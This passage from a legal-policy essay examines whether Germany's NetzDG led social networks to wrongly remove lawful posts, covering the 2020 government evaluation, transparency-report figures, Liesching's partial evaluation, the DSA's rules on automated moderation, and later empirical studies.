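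Eifert thinks the NetzDG's fines may still have led networks to enforce their community standards more strictly. Most German higher regional courts allowed platforms to delete lawful posts under their own rules if they had an objective reason and did not target particular opinions. When weighing the competing interests, the Stuttgart court counted the risk of a NetzDG fine in the platform's favour, so a platform could cite the NetzDG to defend a cautious rule of its own.

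Showing that the NetzDG caused automated removals would require comparing what the same software removed before and after the law, or in Germany and in similar countries. Eifert lacked the data for this comparison. He could not see the networks' internal review, and the figures in the transparency reports counted complaints, so they left out removals made without one. The law gave platforms another reason to filter, but the available evidence does not show that it accounts for the filtering they did.

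These removals also fell outside the NetzDG's safeguards, which, Eifert points out, protected the parties only in the procedures the law regulated. The NetzDG gave users a right to be told why their post was removed after a NetzDG complaint, but not when a community-standards filter removed it.

### Disclosure and human review

In 2021, parliament addressed part of this gap by amending the NetzDG to require networks to describe in their public reports any automated methods they used to detect content for removal. Networks had to explain the type of method, its basic operation and its scope, and give general information about the training data and how they checked the results. But the amendment set no minimum standard of accuracy.

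The Digital Services Act, which has since replaced most of the NetzDG, goes further. It forbids member states to impose a general duty to monitor posts but lets platforms search on their own initiative. A platform that removes a post must normally give the author reasons and say whether it used automated tools to find the post or decide on it. Its transparency reports must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of those tools, which are needed to apply Schulz's test.

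These duties apply whether a platform removes a post as illegal or under its own rules, so a platform can no longer avoid them by handling a case under its community standards. Users of all but the smallest platforms can also complain about a removal, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. The first decision can still be fully automatic, so EU law allows software to take down the newspaper's correction about the selfie, provided that the newspaper learns of it and can get qualified staff involved when it objects.

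## What the evaluations found about wrongful removal

At the 2017 hearing, Schulz asked for an evaluation that would cover the law's effects on fundamental rights. The bill's explanatory memorandum included a promise to evaluate, within three years, how networks handled complaints, what the law cost and whether it had unintended side effects. The government carried out this evaluation in 2020, but nobody involved examined a sample of removed posts to find out how many were lawful.

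### How the government evaluated the law

The justice ministry commissioned a legal opinion from Eifert. He worked from court decisions, legal literature, about 100 press reports, the networks' transparency reports for the first half of 2019, and questionnaires. His brief excluded whether the law was constitutional, so he outlined the dispute over freedom of expression without taking a position. He did look for overblocking as a possible side effect of the law.

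Google, SoundCloud and the petition site Change.org answered his questionnaire, and Facebook sent a short statement. Twitter, TikTok, Reddit and Pinterest did not reply. The lack of a reply from Twitter was the most serious gap, because Twitter received about 62% of all the complaints he counted. Associations, lawyers, prosecutors and the Federal Office of Justice also answered questions, but they could only report what they had come across.

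The German government based its September 2020 report on this opinion. It added findings from the Office, transparency reports up to the end of 2019 and the Federal Statistical Office's measurement of compliance costs. All the figures on complaints and removals came from the companies themselves.

### Complaints and removals

NetzDG complaints rose from about 485,000 in the first half of 2018 to about 806,000 a year later. Nearly all went to Twitter and YouTube.

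| | Twitter | YouTube | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints, January to June 2019 | 499,346 | 304,425 | 674 |
| Share that led to removal | 9.4% | 23.4% | 35.5% |
| Complaints, July to December 2019 | 843,527 | 277,478 | 3,087 |
| Share that led to removal | 16.3% | 25.9% | 18.2% |
| Share of these removals made within 24 hours | 86% | 92% | 87% |

For Facebook in early 2019, Eifert gives 500 complaints and a success rate of 31.8%. The German federal government's *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (2021), a reply to questions from members of parliament for the liberal FDP, shows that these are Facebook's figures for the second half of 2018. It lists 674 complaints for early 2019, of which 239 succeeded. The mistake makes almost no difference to Eifert's overall rate because Facebook reported so few complaints.

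Facebook's count was low mainly because of how it took complaints. Users could flag a post under the community standards beside the post itself, but the NetzDG form was on a separate page that many found hard to find. Twitter and YouTube had built the NetzDG option into their ordinary reporting menus. Facebook counted only complaints submitted through its NetzDG form, and it counted a message about several posts as one complaint, so its 674 complaints concerned 1,050 posts.

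In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook two million euros over its transparency report for the first half of 2018. The Office argued that if a user objects to a post that is illegal under the NetzDG, the objection should, in case of doubt, count as a NetzDG complaint, whichever form the user chose. Facebook had therefore published only some of the complaints it should have counted. The fine, which was not yet final in September 2020, was for incomplete reporting, not for removing too much or too little. The gaps in reporting made the figures for one of the most important networks close to useless for the evaluation.

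The two official documents also give different overall removal rates. Eifert divides the total number of successful complaints to four networks by the total number of complaints, which gives 14.66% for the first half of 2019. Twitter lowers this rate because it received most of the complaints and rejected more than 90% of them. The Bundesregierung puts the average at about 20% but does not explain its calculation. Later data may account for much of the gap, since pooling the Bundesregierung's figures for the second half of 2019 gives 18.7%. The method also affects the result, since counting every network equally gives an average of about 25% for the same six months.

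### Why a removal rate cannot reveal an error rate

The Bundesregierung cited its finding that networks upheld 20% of complaints as evidence against overblocking. Critics had feared that networks would simply accept the complaints they received. The finding is a fair reply to the prediction that a rational provider will remove any reported post if in doubt, at least if providers would be in doubt about most of what users report. It is very weak evidence about whether the networks were right to remove the posts they did.

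YouTube removed 71,168 of the posts reported to it in the first half of 2019. If 1% of those were lawful, it wrongly removed about 700 posts, and if 30% were, about 21,000. Every figure in the transparency report, including the 23.4% removal rate, would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to read the removed posts and judge them under German law.

A low rate is compatible with the behaviour Schulz predicted. Suppose users report 1,000 posts, of which 766 are clearly lawful, 134 are clearly criminal and 100 are doubtful. A network that keeps the clearly lawful posts but deletes every doubtful post along with the criminal ones will remove 234 posts, which is again 23.4%. Liesching, Funke and colleagues (2021) make the same objection without the numbers in *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, an independent partial evaluation led by Marc Liesching, a media lawyer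 in Leipzig. They compare the government's reasoning to concluding that Turkey respects press freedom because 98% of its journalists are not in prison, a figure invented for the comparison.

They also point out that Facebook's removal rate rose from 24% in late 2019 to 38% in early 2020. By the government's reasoning, this would mean that overblocking had become more likely in those six months, which nobody had suggested. The rate depends heavily on what users choose to report, which can change even if the network's standards stay the same.

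Unlike the government, Eifert does not treat the low rate as evidence against overblocking. He notes that it could indicate underblocking, but could equally mean that laypeople report many posts that offend them but are protected by freedom of expression. He found that complaints from specialised complaints bodies succeeded in 18% of cases and those from individuals in 14%, which would fit the idea that experts report more accurately. However, the networks relied on what complainants said about themselves. Twitter later found that only 0.7% of the complaints filed in the name of such a body really came from one, according to Liesching and colleagues.

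### Fast decisions and few hearings

In the second half of 2019, the networks made about 88% of their removals within 24 hours of the complaint and another 9.4% within 48 hours. Only 0.7% took longer than seven days. The German government took this as a sign that the deadlines were workable, but added that the data could not be used to judge the quality of the decisions.

The speed of removals is ambiguous evidence of wrongful removal. The 24-hour limit applied only to manifestly unlawful posts, so either most of the removed posts were obvious cases or the networks treated difficult posts as obvious. When Eifert asked the companies what share of the content was manifestly unlawful, one answered 95% and another 8.69%, so they were probably not measuring the same thing. The transparency reports did not have to separate obvious cases from the rest.

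For late 2019, Twitter reported 2,502 cases in which a post's legality depended on whether a factual claim was true or on other facts. It gave the author a chance to make a statement in 137 of them, or about 5%, and took longer than the usual seven days to decide in no more than 227.

This supports Schulz's point about missing knowledge, because Twitter decided about 95% of the cases it classed as depending on facts without hearing the person most likely to defend the post. It does not prove that Twitter got those 2,365 cases wrong, since some claims can be checked in public sources and some complainants may have sent documents. The number is also small compared with the 137,171 complaints that led to removals on Twitter in the same period. If wrongful removals under the NetzDG were concentrated in disputes about facts, there may not have been very many.

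### What the government and Eifert concluded

The German government concluded that there were no signs of overblocking at the time. It based this on the removal rate and the court cases it knew of. Users had sued over deleted posts and suspended accounts, but as far as the government knew, these disputes all arose from reports under the community standards or from the networks' own searches, not from NetzDG complaints.

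Eifert reached a similar conclusion with more reservations. He wrote that a clear judgement would require a comprehensive review of the content, and he had no decisions he could check. Without that review, the belief that the NetzDG leads to systematic overblocking remained "bloße Spekulation" (mere speculation). He also called it implausible, because neither the networks nor the associations nor the media had reported that the fear had come true, although all of them had been alert to it. Experts at a workshop in Berlin in November 2019 had all agreed that it had not come true.

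The silence of observers is some evidence against widespread wrongful removal, because journalists and lawyers who opposed the law were looking for examples, and mass deletion of lawful political posts would have been hard to hide. But this evidence is strongest for prominent users and flagrant mistakes. A user who loses an ordinary comment about a local dispute has little reason to call a newspaper, and may well believe the network's notice that the comment was illegal.

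Schulz had already conceded in 2019 that there was too little data to show overblocking. He and Eifert therefore agreed that data was missing, but they based their assumptions without it on different things. Schulz relied on a prediction from the networks' incentives, and Eifert on the absence of reported harm.

In spring 2021, FDP members of parliament asked the government how it defined overblocking, why it had not commissioned an empirical study and whether it planned one. The government described overblocking as deleting too much and too quickly under the pressure of fines, repeated that it saw no indications of it and announced no study. There was also no outside monitoring of complaints procedures at the time, because the contract with the monitoring firm had ended in 2020 and a new tender had not yet produced a successor.

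According to the reply, the government does not automatically regard it as overblocking when a network receives a NetzDG complaint and removes a lawful post for breaking its community standards, since a platform may have stricter rules than the criminal code. This affects every attempt to measure overblocking, because on this view most removals can hardly count as evidence against the law. In late 2020, YouTube removed 73,477 posts after NetzDG complaints but based only 1,865 of those removals, or 2.5%, on the NetzDG, down from 27.7% in early 2018. Over the same period, removals after such complaints under YouTube's own rules rose from 42,121 to 71,612.

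YouTube may have rewritten its rules to cover more of what German law forbids, or its reviewers may have begun to apply the existing rules more broadly. Either way, they removed nearly all these posts without needing to decide whether the posts were criminal. A study limited to removals that YouTube attributed to the NetzDG would have missed them.

### Liesching's partial evaluation

Liesching and colleagues focused their study on these removals. They compared the transparency reports of Facebook, YouTube and Twitter from 2018 to 2020 and sent the three companies a questionnaire. Twitter, which had not replied to Eifert, answered that 75% of its deletions and blocks in 2018 and 2019 were based on its own rules and 25% on the NetzDG.

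Before looking for overblocking, the team considered what evidence could reveal it and rejected both removal rates, for the reasons given above, and collections of individual cases. A preliminary search had found some questionable Twitter suspensions, including one over a post suggesting water cannon for demonstrations by coronavirus sceptics. But the team could not judge millions of decisions from a few cases, and Twitter had justified most of these suspensions under its rules on abuse and harassment. The team would have preferred a large test in which lawyers select posts for each type of offence, report them and record the networks' decisions. They thought only a publicly funded evaluation could afford it.

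Five criteria remained:

- how many removals rest on community standards and how many on the NetzDG
- how quickly the networks remove posts after a complaint
- whether the Federal Office of Justice had taken action against networks for failing to delete posts
- whether the safeguards against overblocking, such as longer deadlines and co-regulation, work in practice
- what the networks themselves say about overblocking

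The main argument, made under the first criterion, is that the networks made overblocking part of their own rules. They wrote broad community standards that overlap with the German criminal provisions, checked every complaint against those standards first and removed most posts at that stage.

According to the FDP's summary in the federal government's reply, the study found indications of overblocking by these criteria. It also found, according to the same summary, that the record of fines and the monitoring reports suggest the NetzDG had no direct and significant regulatory effect. Because a law with no effect cannot cause overblocking, both findings can be true only if the NetzDG worked indirectly, by changing the networks' own rules and how strictly they applied them.

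The study does not establish that indirect effect, because each criterion has another plausible explanation. A global company would rather apply one set of rules than many countries' criminal codes, so it would probably check its own standards first even without the NetzDG. Fast removal may mean that the posts were easy to judge. A lack of action over posts left online may mean that networks deleted too much, that they complied or that the Office was cautious. Liesching and colleagues also report contrary evidence from later monitoring, in which networks removed the same share of reported unlawful posts as in tests made before the law, or a smaller one. They conclude that these limited tests do not point to overblocking, as far as they allow any inference.

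The study weakens the government's conclusion but does not prove the opposite. It shows that the official evaluation checked for wrongful removals mainly in a category the networks seldom used.

### Later studies

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University in the United States, assessed deleted posts, which the official evaluation had not done. For *Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024), its researchers collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in Germany, France and Sweden and later checked which had disappeared. Legal experts then judged the deleted comments under national law. In the German samples, 99.7% of deleted comments on Facebook and 98.9% on YouTube were lawful.

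Unlike a removal rate, these figures show how much of the deleted content was lawful, but they cover all deleted comments on the selected pages, whether or not anyone had filed a NetzDG complaint. Outside researchers also cannot tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter deleted a comment. There is little reason to blame the NetzDG, because at least 87.5% of the deleted comments were lawful in every French and Swedish sample too, and neither country had that law. The study provides strong evidence that much of the content deleted from social media is lawful, but only weak evidence about the reasons for its deletion.

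Economists have come closer to isolating the law's effect, but they measured hate speech, not wrongful removal. In *Combating Online Hate Speech* (2021), Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko compared tweets from Germany and Austria before and after the NetzDG took effect. The two countries share a language, so a change only in Germany is more likely to come from the German law. On sensitive topics, the intensity of hate speech fell by about two percentage points, or 6 to 11% of its average level, and the number of original hateful tweets fell by 11%.

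This is better evidence of causation than anything in the transparency reports, and it contradicts the idea that the law had no effect. But it does not show whether Twitter deleted more or users wrote more cautiously, or how much of the missing speech was illegal. A tweet can be hateful without breaking German criminal law, so the 11% may include lawful tweets. Supporters of the law may welcome their loss, but Schulz would object to it.

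In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz estimate that the NetzDG reduced hate crimes against refugees by 1% for every standard deviation in far-right social media use, so the reduction was larger where such use was more common. The effect is modest, but it matters for the proportionality test as an estimate of the law's benefit. The number of lawful posts that networks removed because of the NetzDG remains unknown.
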